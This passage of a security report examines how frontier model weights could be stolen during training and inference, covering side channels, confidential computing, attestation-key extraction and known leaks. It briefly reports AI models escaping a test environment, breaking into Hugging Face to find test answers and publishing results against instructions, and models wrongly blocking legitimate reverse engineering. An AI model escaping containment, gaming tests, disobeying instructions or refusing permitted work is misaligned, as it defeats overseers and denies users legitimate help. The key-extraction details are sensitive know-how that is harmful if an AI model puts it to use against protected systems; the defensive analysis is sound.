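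This is direct disclosure, and clearing the memory between programs prevents it. Some software may also pass fragments of weights through local memory, but the published attack recovered text.

Timing attacks on chat services also target text. Many services send an answer a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the connection can still see each packet's size and arrival time, and may be able to guess the topic or some of the wording. A service may also store its intermediate results for a prompt in a KV cache and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The second answer then starts sooner, so a customer who times their own requests might discover what someone else has asked. Rakin mentions the KV cache as a privacy risk on shared systems.

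These attacks can do serious harm to users, but they don't help anyone steal the model. Packet sizes depend on the text, and delays depend on the amount of work and what the service has stored. Another model with the same architecture but completely different weights could produce the same delays.

### Who shares a machine with a frontier model?

A customer of a frontier service usually can't run code on the GPUs that hold the weights. The trillion-weight model fills three whole machines, and its owner has little reason to rent out part of them. Yan and colleagues considered a ban on sharing servers an extreme defence because it wastes capacity, but it wastes little when one model needs whole machines anyway. However, companies publish few details about how they assign machines, so outsiders can't confirm that they never share these servers.

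GPU sharing is more common with small models. Cloud providers can let several customers' programs take turns on one GPU or use it at the same time. A company that adapts a small model and serves it on a shared GPU risks having another customer steal its weights, particularly on the workstation GPUs that *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* attacked.

Even a machine with a single owner can run code that the owner shouldn't trust, such as programs written by a model. On a vulnerable machine, the *GPUBreach* attack would let any such program with ordinary GPU access take control of the host. A developer can avoid this by running these programs on machines that hold no valuable weights.

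Separate machines don't help if the attacker is the administrator, as in the SGX experiment. The administrator could work for the developer or a cloud partner.

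## Does encrypting memory in use protect the weights?

Confidential computing is meant to stop a server's administrator from reading the memory of programs running on it. The processor encrypts that memory with a key the administrator never gets, and the developer releases the weights only to servers that can show they have this protection. This shuts out many people who could otherwise copy a model, but it also makes a few small keys as valuable as the weights. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed how to steal some of those keys.

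### How a server gets the weights

On current Nvidia systems, a protected model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the main processor (CPU) encrypts. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX, the target of the activation-function attack, protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

A typical set-up works as follows:

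1. The developer encrypts the weight files and keeps the decryption key in a key service on separate machines.
2. The CPU starts the virtual machine and computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The CPU signs a report that contains this hash, using a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. This is called attestation.
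4. The GPU starts in confidential mode, agrees on encryption keys with its driver inside the virtual machine, and signs a report about its own firmware.
5. The key service checks both reports and compares the hashes with its list of approved versions. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, and the GPU decrypts them.

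*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the GPU's part of this process on an Nvidia H100. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacturing. A chain of five certificates connects the key that signs the report to Nvidia's root certificate, and the program that verifies the report uses an Nvidia service to check whether any of them have been revoked. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. The program compares these hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

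### What Nvidia encrypts and what it doesn't

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver passes data to it through a shared area called a bounce buffer, which the host computer can also see. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the driver encrypts this data with a 256-bit key and a counter that changes with every message. If the driver sends the same data twice, an observer sees two different encrypted versions.

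The table shows how well Nvidia's last two generations of data-centre GPUs, Hopper and Blackwell, protect the weights at each point. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell includes the B100 and B200. NVLink is the fast connection between GPUs.

| Location of the weights | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
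| NVLink, with eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Plain | Encrypted |
| The GPU's own memory | Plain, with access control | Sources disagree |
| The GPU's arithmetic units | Plain | Plain |

A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could compromise the unencrypted NVLink traffic on Hopper. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so attackers may struggle to find equipment that can decode the signals.

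Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts HBM, the memory in the same package as the GPU chip. According to *CloakLM*, weights are stored there unencrypted on both generations because encryption would slow down every memory access too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists HBM encryption among the B100's improvements, but no B100 was available for its tests. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for GPU memory in passing and don't explain what the keys encrypt.

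Although HBM on Hopper is unencrypted, a firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading the protected part, as ACM Queue describes. A physical attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues say this would probably destroy the chip, and Nvidia's threat model excludes it. CPU memory comes on modules that an attacker can pull out of their slots. The weights may therefore be safer from a physical attacker in unencrypted HBM than the keys are in encrypted CPU memory.

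Gu and colleagues also tested what a hostile host could still observe. They read about 4.2 million register addresses on the H100. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values whose meaning Nvidia has not documented. The host could also see unencrypted details about commands, such as their order, and could estimate the size of some data transfers from how long they took. None of this exposed weights, but the researchers could only infer how the weights are protected as they travel through CUDA, Nvidia's main programming system, because the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source.

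### A small key protects a large file

At four bits per weight, the trillion-weight model has about 16 billion times as many bits as a 256-bit key that decrypts it. RAND therefore worries more about side channels that leak keys than about those that leak weights. The simulation by Qaiss and colleagues showed a similar contrast between an AES key and an image network.

A thief could steal either of two kinds of key. One decrypts the weight files, but the thief still needs a copy of the encrypted files. The other is an attestation key, which lets the thief sign a false report that an ordinary server is a protected one, then send it to the key service and request the decryption key. If the service accepts the report, the developer's own system delivers the weights to the thief's machine. The thief still has to reach the key service, which a careful developer won't leave open to the internet.

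### Reading keys off the memory bus

In 2025, three groups of experiments showed that stealing such keys takes little money. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. The CPU encrypts everything it sends to the module, but on servers it does so without the changing counter that Nvidia uses between CPU and GPU. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the encryption depends only on the key, the data and the memory address:

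ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

As long as the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address gives the same ciphertext. An attacker who learns which ciphertext belongs to which value can build a dictionary and look up later ciphertexts in it.

A dictionary is of little direct use against weights. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight 16-bit weights, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible blocks, too many to list. Less direct methods may do better. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through "ciphertext side channels", but doesn't give the model's size.

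Cryptographic programs are easier targets because they often choose from a short list of values. To sign a report with the widely used ECDSA method, a program picks a random secret number k and uses it in a long calculation, a few bits at a time. If it handles four bits at a time, it needs a table of 16 precomputed values and picks one for each piece of k. An attacker who recognises the encrypted versions of these values learns four bits from each choice, so 64 choices reveal a 256-bit k. The attacker can then calculate the signing key d:

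d = (s · k − h) / r

Here s and r are the two parts of the signature, and h is the hash of the signed message, all of which the attacker knows. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so the attacker can calculate d exactly. One signature can therefore be enough to steal the key that signs all future reports.

The three attacks differ in their equipment and in what they obtained.

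| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel technology | SGX | SGX | SGX and TDX |
| AMD technology | SEV-SNP | – | SEV-SNP |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory accesses | Records ciphertext | Records ciphertext |
| Main result | Access to SGX memory | SGX attestation key | Attestation key for SGX and TDX |

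Researchers at KU Leuven and other universities developed Battering RAM, an interposer that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. It behaves normally while the computer starts and checks its memory. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Intel, this let the researchers read and write any SGX-protected memory, so an attacker wouldn't need a dictionary. SecurityWeek reports that the same team had earlier broken AMD's protection with $10 worth of equipment.

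WireTap records memory traffic without altering the data. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the interposer from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They slowed the traffic enough to record it with cheap equipment and extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, as SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports.

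TEE.fail is the attack most relevant to AI because it works on newer servers and on TDX, which Nvidia's confidential mode can use. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that confidential computing creates.) Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5 memory with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated logic analysers (*Poster*, 2026). Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000.

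The attacker needs administrator rights as well as physical access. The equipment can monitor only one memory channel, while a server with TDX has at least 16. Chuang and colleagues therefore changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. They also paused the protected program at chosen moments and kept emptying the CPU's cache, so the processor had to fetch the data from memory again.

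SGX and TDX rely on the same Intel-signed program for attestation. The researchers extracted its key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys from a cryptographic program in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but it doesn't hide the signals on the memory bus.

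None of these experiments targeted a key to a model's weights. The closest case is an attack on Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all share one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one computer's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the secrets of the whole network. An AI company that gave every server the same weight key could suffer a similar loss if an attacker compromised one server.

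### What forged reports meant for GPUs

Chuang and colleagues combined a forged TDX report with a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer. Software from the company Phala accepted the two as proof of a single protected server, so the researchers didn't need to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. They then ran GPU programs, including the interface of a language model, that appeared to be protected but were not.

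The GPU's signature was real, but the software could not reliably verify that the GPU belonged to the computer that sent the report. In a design like Phala's, the CPU's attestation is supposed to tie the GPU to that computer, so an attacker who can forge the CPU's report can also misuse the GPU's report.

An attacker can buy a server of a supported type, take it apart at home, and extract its attestation key without ever having access to the developer's servers. They can then use the key to sign reports for other machines. This is a serious problem for networks that let anyone join with a valid report, which were the main target of the research. A company that serves its own model can also require the report to come from a machine it owns. The thief would then have to attack one of those machines, which usually means getting someone into the data centre.

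### What the vendors said, and what has changed since

Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but does not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

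Nvidia's own documents suggest stronger protection than the CPU makers promise. In August 2025, two months before TEE.fail became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed "protection against basic physical attacks" as a goal and specified that interposers on DDR memory should not be able to leak data. They excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. However, Nvidia leaves the protection of that memory to the CPU makers. An interposer built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts is hard to call sophisticated, so customers who relied on Nvidia's description expected a defence that the whole system didn't provide.

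Better memory encryption is possible. The version of SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertexts. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up on servers to increase the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. *TEE Anchor* adds that Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly because it was slow, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

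The available fixes therefore concern where a machine is and who owns it. Chuang and colleagues describe two that operators have begun to adopt. One checks that the server is in a secure cloud data centre, and the other accepts only specific CPUs known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its machines, so that a valid hardware report alone is no longer enough to establish trust. These measures stop an attacker who extracts a key at home, but not an employee who can open an approved server.

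In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed that some keys can be stolen without opening the server. The paper describes a software-only attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, called Milan. The researchers first used a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware to run their own code on it. They then used a second flaw, in the component that controls access to permanently stored secrets, to read the seed of the attestation key.

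AMD designed the attestation key to depend on both this seed and the firmware version, so that a server with old, vulnerable firmware can't pass as an updated one. But someone who has the seed can calculate the key for any version. New firmware may prevent further thefts, but a seed that has already been stolen can still be used this way. The attack affects Milan, an older generation of processors, so a developer can avoid the risk by refusing attestation reports from Milan servers.

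### What the protection costs

Encrypting memory in use slows inference only slightly if the operator sets up the software properly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs with and without this protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with improved software | under 1% |
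| Inference on four GPUs, model with 229 billion weights | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, same model | about 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with standard software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so an independent test would be useful. Nvidia also reports minimal overheads for inference on Blackwell, but it too has a commercial interest in the result.

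Protection slows standard software much more than improved software because standard software has the CPU give the GPU a long series of small tasks for each token. Encrypting the command channel increased the time to hand over each task from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test that imitated one step of text generation with 181 tasks, protection increased the total time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one task, protection increased the time from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds, or less than 4 percent.

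Loading the weights isn't a serious obstacle either. The encrypted link to each GPU carried about 10 GB per second. Splitting the 2 TB model across 24 GPUs puts about 83 GB on each, which would load in less than ten seconds if all the links ran at that speed.

Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange far more data. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire 10 to 13 percent slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. If a frontier run cost $300 million and slowed down by the same share, protection would add more than $30 million. This estimate is rough because the tests used models of 41 and about 43 billion weights on one server.

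### Covering a whole training cluster

On Blackwell, one virtual machine can include up to eight GPUs. The trillion-weight model at 16 bits needs three servers, so even inference may send data between protected machines. A training run with 6,144 GPUs, like Poolside's, needs 768 servers. The software has to encrypt all the traffic between them, and the servers have to check one another's attestations.

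Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, though they consider it harder to handle in confidential mode. Normally, network cards copy data directly between GPU memories in different servers. In confidential mode, devices outside the protected boundary can't access that memory, so the data may have to go through bounce buffers. At the 10 gigabytes per second measured for each GPU, that route would run at a fifth of the 50 gigabytes per second a 400-gigabit network card can carry.

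Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system could reduce this problem. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected area that covers 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and runs nearly as fast as it would without encryption. That is enough for all 24 chips of the trillion-weight model. StorageReview calls the NVL72 the first system to extend the protection to a whole rack and reports that every connection in it is encrypted. A run with 6,144 GPUs would still need 86 such racks and a protected network between them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports Nvidia's claim that its DOCA software can encrypt data end to end at up to 800 gigabits per second. These are a vendor's claims and press reports based on them, and they don't show how much encryption would slow down a training run of this size.

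A large cluster also gives an attacker more machines to try. Under full ZeRO, GPUs exchange weights, so one server that joined the run with a forged attestation report could collect much or all of the model without breaking into any other machine.

Attestation is also harder to use when the software changes often. An inference service can run the same approved version for weeks, while researchers may change their training code several times a day. Each change produces a new hash, which the key service has to approve. If the researchers can approve hashes themselves, any of them could approve a program that copies the weights.

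### Who can no longer read the weights

Confidential computing reduces the number of people the developer has to trust. It shuts out the cloud company's administrators, an intruder who has taken over the operating system, and anyone who has compromised the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. To get around it, any of them would need a flaw in the protection or a device like an interposer, which someone has to install in the server unnoticed.

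Encrypting memory in use helps most when another company runs the servers, because the developer can't choose or supervise that company's staff. Nvidia's confidential mode also adds some smaller protections. It blocks the remote maintenance controller from reading customers' data on the GPU, and turns off the performance counters that can reveal a model's architecture.

The developer still has to trust the chip makers, the people who run the key service, and the software inside the virtual machine. Attestation identifies that software but doesn't show that it has no flaws. If a serving program opens a malicious pickle message, the attacker's code runs inside the protected area and can read the decrypted weights. Gu and colleagues warn that any compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

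Confidential computing also does not remove the physical side channels of the arithmetic, because the GPU still multiplies unencrypted weights. A probe like the one Horvath and colleagues used for *Kraken* would still pick up signals from those weights.

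## What distinguishes the two stages as targets?

An intruder can copy a weights file during training or inference, but the side-channel attacks described so far have recovered weight values only while a chip was running a model whose weights stayed the same. The two stages also differ in who can reach the weights, how long they are exposed, and who might notice a theft.

The table compares the stages for the trillion-weight model, with the same example numbers of copies as before.

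| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Complete copies | One spread over the cluster, many stored checkpoints, perhaps twenty more for reinforcement learning | Perhaps 200 in working memory, plus the stored files |
| Location | The developer's own or rented clusters and storage | Several regions, cloud partners, a few customers' premises |
| People with access | Researchers and engineers who often load and copy checkpoints | Operations staff at several companies, few of whom need to read the files |
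| Contact with the internet | Not needed for the calculation, but useful for software, data and remote work | Constant, because strangers supply the inputs |
| How long the same weights are exposed | Seconds in the chips, months or more in stored checkpoints | Weeks or months |
| Use to a thief | Ready to run if it comes from late in training | Ready to run |
| Ease of noticing a theft | Large internal transfers are routine, but large outgoing ones are not | A lot of data leaves every day |

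### Who can reach the weights, and who would notice

More copies don't raise the risk of theft in proportion, because the replicas run the same software. If each of the 200 replicas had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a break-in per year, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 18 percent. The chances aren't independent, though, since a software flaw exposes all the replicas at once, and a thief needs only one copy. The number of copies matters more for physical attacks and bribery, because each additional site has its own technicians and guards.

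During training, a researcher who wants to compare two checkpoints has to load both, so an insider who copies a checkpoint may seem to be doing normal work. Copying would be harder to explain on a machine that only serves users, because an operator can start, stop and monitor a deployed model without opening its weight files.

Inference can't avoid contact with the public. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a company could continue inference at all at SL5. A training cluster can be much more isolated, but the few connections it keeps can still be breached. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills in a closed research environment whose only network access was through a program that fetched software packages. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in that program, gained further permissions, moved to other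 machines and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. A thief inside a research network could use the same kind of gap to send weights out, though the models weren't trying to do that.

Weight theft is easier to detect from outgoing traffic at a training cluster than at an inference service. A service that generates 500 billion tokens a day sends out about 2 TB of text, as much data as a trillion-weight model. A training cluster doesn't send answers to users, so 2 TB leaving it for the internet should stand out if anyone is monitoring the traffic.

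Weights stolen at either stage free the thief from the provider's refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for this reason when it investigated the July break-in, after Claude Opus and Fable mistook its reverse engineering for an attack and blocked it. A thief in the research environment may also find versions that were never trained to refuse. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026) explains that researchers often use these "helpful-only" variants in evaluations.

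An outsider without inside access will usually start with the inference service, because it has to accept their requests. A spy agency that has recruited a researcher may do better with training checkpoints, particularly if it wants an unreleased model.

### Why side-channel attacks use fixed weights

Correlation power analysis (CPA) combines many recordings of the same secret value, in this case a weight. If the weight changes partway through, no single candidate value is right for all the recordings.

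In the earlier toy example, the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the equipment reads 10 units plus half a unit per set bit. Suppose the weight changes from 1 to 3 after the second trace. The products are then 1, 2, 9 and 15, so the attacker records 10.5, 10.5, 11 and 12. The correlation is 0.82 for candidate 1, 0.94 for candidate 3, and 1 for candidate 19, a weight the chip never used.

Real attacks need far more than four traces. *BarraCUDA* recorded a Jetson Nano for ten days. A training run that updates its weights every ten seconds would change them 86,400 times in that period, while a deployed model's weights might not change at all.

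An attacker can also know the inputs more easily during inference, because a customer can write their own prompts. In training, the software chooses the examples, usually in a shuffled order that an outsider doesn't know. In image networks, batch normalisation uses stored statistics during inference but the current batch's statistics during training, as Qaiss and colleagues explain. An attacker who wanted to calculate the inputs to the next layer during training would therefore need every image in the batch. Language models usually avoid this problem by normalising each token separately.

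### How long does a weight have to stay the same?

Fillo and colleagues mention that an attacker can observe a network's physical signals during inference or training, but their attack covers only inference. The estimates below are inferences from published figures, not results of an attack on a training run.

During training, weights change only once per batch, which can contain many examples. Fillo and colleagues needed at most 263 traces to reliably find the weight they targeted. If the same small processor trained its network in batches of 500 examples, it would multiply each weight by 500 inputs before changing it. An attacker who knew those inputs might need only one batch to find a weight.

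A language model's batches are much larger. If a cluster divides a batch of 16 million tokens among 64 copies of the model, each copy multiplies the same weights by data from 250,000 tokens before the next update. That is close to the average of 300,000 traces that *BarraCUDA* needed for an 8-bit weight. However, a GPU handles many tokens at once, so their signals overlap. Horvath and colleagues also recorded each input 500 times in their attack on the RTX 4090 to average out the noise, but a training batch doesn't normally repeat its examples.

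The other weights change too, but this may not matter much in the first layer. Fillo and colleagues drew new values for all the weights after every 100 profiling traces, and their templates still worked because the changes in the other weights only added noise. In deeper layers, the inputs depend on the weights in earlier layers, so the attacker would have to know those weights at every step.

Late in training, an attacker might be able to combine traces from several steps because the weights change little between them. With the Adam update rule, a weight whose derivative stays steady moves by about the learning rate at each step. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in the 16-bit BF16 format are about 0.00006 apart. At a learning rate of 0.0003, typical of the peak of pre-training, a weight of that size can move by about five values in one step. At 0.000001, common in reinforcement learning, it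 would take about 60 steps to move by one value.

The small updates in *SparseRL-Sync* support the same conclusion. Sending only the changed weights made transfers at least 32 times smaller, which suggests that no more than about 3 percent of the 16-bit values changed per step. If the changes were spread evenly, a weight would keep its value for 30 steps or more.

When a weight changes at this stage, it usually moves to a nearby value, and the first bits of the sums may stay the same. An attacker who combined traces from many late steps might therefore recover something like an average of the weights over those steps. That average could still be useful, since Poolside made its final base model by averaging ten late checkpoints.

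Early in training, this approach would probably fail. If only a tenth of the traces come from the value the attacker is testing and the rest are unrelated to it, the expected correlation falls to a tenth, so the attacker needs about a hundred times as many traces. Collecting them takes more training steps, during which the weights keep changing.

Some training, such as fine-tuning with LoRA, doesn't change the original weights. A long training run of this kind is as good a target for stealing those weights as inference, except that the attacker doesn't know the inputs.

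A checkpoint saved to disk is also fixed, but CPA needs the signal a chip gives off as it multiplies the weights by varying inputs. The chip does this when someone runs the checkpoint to test it, which is inference. An attacker with a probe in a training cluster might do best to wait for such a test. They could also target the checkpoint encryption key, which may stay the same while the weights change.

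### Where the stages overlap

Training and inference overlap, partly because reinforcement learning runs inference during training. RAND's definition of the public interface also includes fine-tuning by customers, so a company may have to run training jobs for outsiders on a finished model.

Staff use models for some time before the public can. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system made nearly 3,000 internal documents public. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that a draft blog post among them said the company had finished training Claude Mythos, and that Anthropic confirmed it was already testing its new model with select customers. The limited release followed on 7 April. Until then, Mythos belonged to neither stage in the usual sense, because its training was apparently over and outsiders were running it,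 but Anthropic still described it as in development.

Two events in July 2026 show why a model needs protection even while only its developer uses it. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, according to Transformer, an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite instructions to keep them private. Benchmark results are much smaller than weights, but the model found a way out that its developer hadn't intended. Transformer also warns that a malicious insider could get an AI model to hand its own weights to a foreign government.

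The same GPUs can train a model one week and serve users the next. If a company moved machines between the two jobs, a hidden probe or interposer would stay in place. An attacker who installed one during training could wait until the machine held fixed weights and accepted prompts from customers.

### What thieves have taken so far

Publicly known cases involve copied documents far more often than copied weights. No court has established the facts of the cases marked "alleged" in the table.

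| Case | What was taken or exposed | Stage | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | After training | A copy shared with researchers |
| A Mistral model, 2024 | Weights in reduced precision | After training | A copy shared with a customer |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Documents on chips and cluster software | Systems used for both | Uploads to a personal cloud account |
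| Google processor files, charges in 2026 | Documents on processor security (alleged) | Neither | Messaging channels and photographs of screens |
| xAI's lawsuit over Grok | Secrets about the chatbot (alleged) | Not reported | A former engineer |
| Anthropic documents, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 internal documents | Neither | A default setting |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Use of the model (reported) | Inference | A contractor's access |
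| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Datasets and credentials | Neither | AI agents that escaped a test |
| OpenAI's meeting room, charges in 2026 | Confidential conversations (alleged) | Neither | A hidden recorder |

In the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, the developers had already given the weights to outsiders. Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a copy publicly. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Nobody had to break into a training cluster or a public service. These cases most resemble the setting where another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

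The best-documented insider case is that of Ding, who was a software engineer at Google. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026) describes how he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. According to the 2025 indictment, he took more than 1,000 files, which covered Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Neither NDTV Profit nor ITPro mentions weights, but ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* (2026) notes that Google uses these systems to train and serve large models, so the documents would help a rival with both stages.

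A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's reason, that the evidence didn't prove Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stand, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

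The uploads went on for almost a year, but the roughly 2,000 pages that prosecutors presented at the trial would take up only a few megabytes as plain text, compared with 2 TB for the trillion-weight model. The case is good evidence that an insider can take documents slowly, but not that the same method would work for weights.

The difference in size is even clearer in the case of three engineers accused of stealing processor secrets from Google and other companies. San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google* (2026) reports that one of them allegedly moved hundreds of files to a communications platform. After Google revoked her access in August 2023, she and her husband allegedly spent months photographing hundreds of screens of confidential information. If each screen showed 2,000 weights, photographing a trillion weights would take 500 million pictures.

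Two other cases involve insiders. xAI is suing a former engineer who allegedly stole secrets about its Grok chatbot before joining a competitor. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* (2026) doesn't specify the secrets. Prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* (2026) adds that the device was inside toilet paper behind a television. The alleged physical eavesdropping targeted conversations rather than chips.

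The Mythos case is easily mistaken for weight theft, but the intruders reportedly gained use of the model, not its weights. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum began using the model on the day of its limited release. They used a contractor's access and guessed the model's online location with help from data exposed in an earlier breach at another company, Mercor. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond a vendor's systems. If the report is accurate, the group could run the model only until someone closed the account, while a thief with the weights could have kept running it indefinitely.

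None of these accounts from 2025 and 2026 reports that anyone copied a frontier model's weights, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has alleged it in the distillation campaigns. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (2026), writes more generally that only a few cases of stolen weights are known. At the end of September, Alper reports, US Congress member Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their weights.

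### Would anyone hear of a side-channel theft?

None of these cases involved recovering weights from a chip through a side channel, but this is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. According to RAND, most operations by highly resourced states never become public, and most advanced intruders stay in a network undetected for years.

A side-channel attack may be even harder to discover. A passive probe doesn't log in or open files, so the software it monitors records nothing unusual. The LLaMA leak became known because someone posted the weights, and a state that wanted a model for itself would have no reason to publish them.

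Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that such a theft has happened. If a theft had a 5 percent chance of becoming public, the absence of any known case should lower the estimate only to about 9.5 percent. If it had a 90 percent chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall to about 1 percent.

The experiments are better evidence than the lack of incidents. They show that recovering a large model's weights through a physical side channel still faces unsolved problems. The known leaks show that thieves have had easier ways to get weights. But state agencies may have methods that outside researchers don't know about.

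If a thief used a side channel to steal only the key that decrypts the weights, the theft might never be recorded as a side-channel attack. Investigators who later found the copied weights might blame a stolen password or a dishonest employee, because those explanations are more familiar and the probe could be gone by then.

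## What protects weights at each stage, and how far has it been put in place?

The known leaks of weights and documents went through ordinary access, so the first defences are basic security controls. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) recommends that companies encrypt weight files, store them on secure servers rather than local devices, and give each person only the access their role requires. It also recommends keeping an inventory of models and separating the systems that process weights from the rest of the company's network.

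In its table of these controls, RAND recommends regular backups of the weights and lists theft among the threats that backups address. Backups help a company recover from sabotage or a failed disk, but each one is also another copy that a thief could steal.

### Training: using weights without handing them over

A copy-resistant interface lets researchers use checkpoints without handling the files. A researcher asks a program to run a test on a checkpoint, and the program returns the scores but has no command that returns the file. If the program limits each result to 1 MB, an insider would need two million results to take 2 TB of weights, even if the results contained nothing else.

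The SL5 Task Force has turned this idea into a network design in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1). The design places every machine that directly reads protected weights in a "Weight Enclave", whether the machine is used for training, inference or research into the model's inner workings. An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. A larger research network surrounds the enclaves, where people and AI models can try out less thoroughly checked code in confined environments.

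Neither network connects to the internet. An air gap like this would have removed the package-fetching program through which OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026. But researchers still need software and training data from outside, and either could carry an attack. The draft requires all outside data to stay in a separate staging area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening methods can't stop sophisticated attackers.

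The draft also calls for two people to approve critical operations on the weights. If one employee in a hundred would help a thief and the company paired its staff at random, both members would be willing in only about one pair in 10,000. The benefit is smaller if colleagues recruit each other, or if the second person approves requests without reading them. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder. Software can enforce the rule by splitting a key so that neither person's part works alone.

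### Inference: keeping the public side away from the weights

An operator can't disconnect a public service from the internet, but it can make the weights harder for outsiders to reach. It can receive requests and decode uploaded images on machines that hold no weights, replace unsafe message formats such as pickle, and install security fixes quickly. Confidential computing can also keep administrators from accessing the memory that holds the weights.

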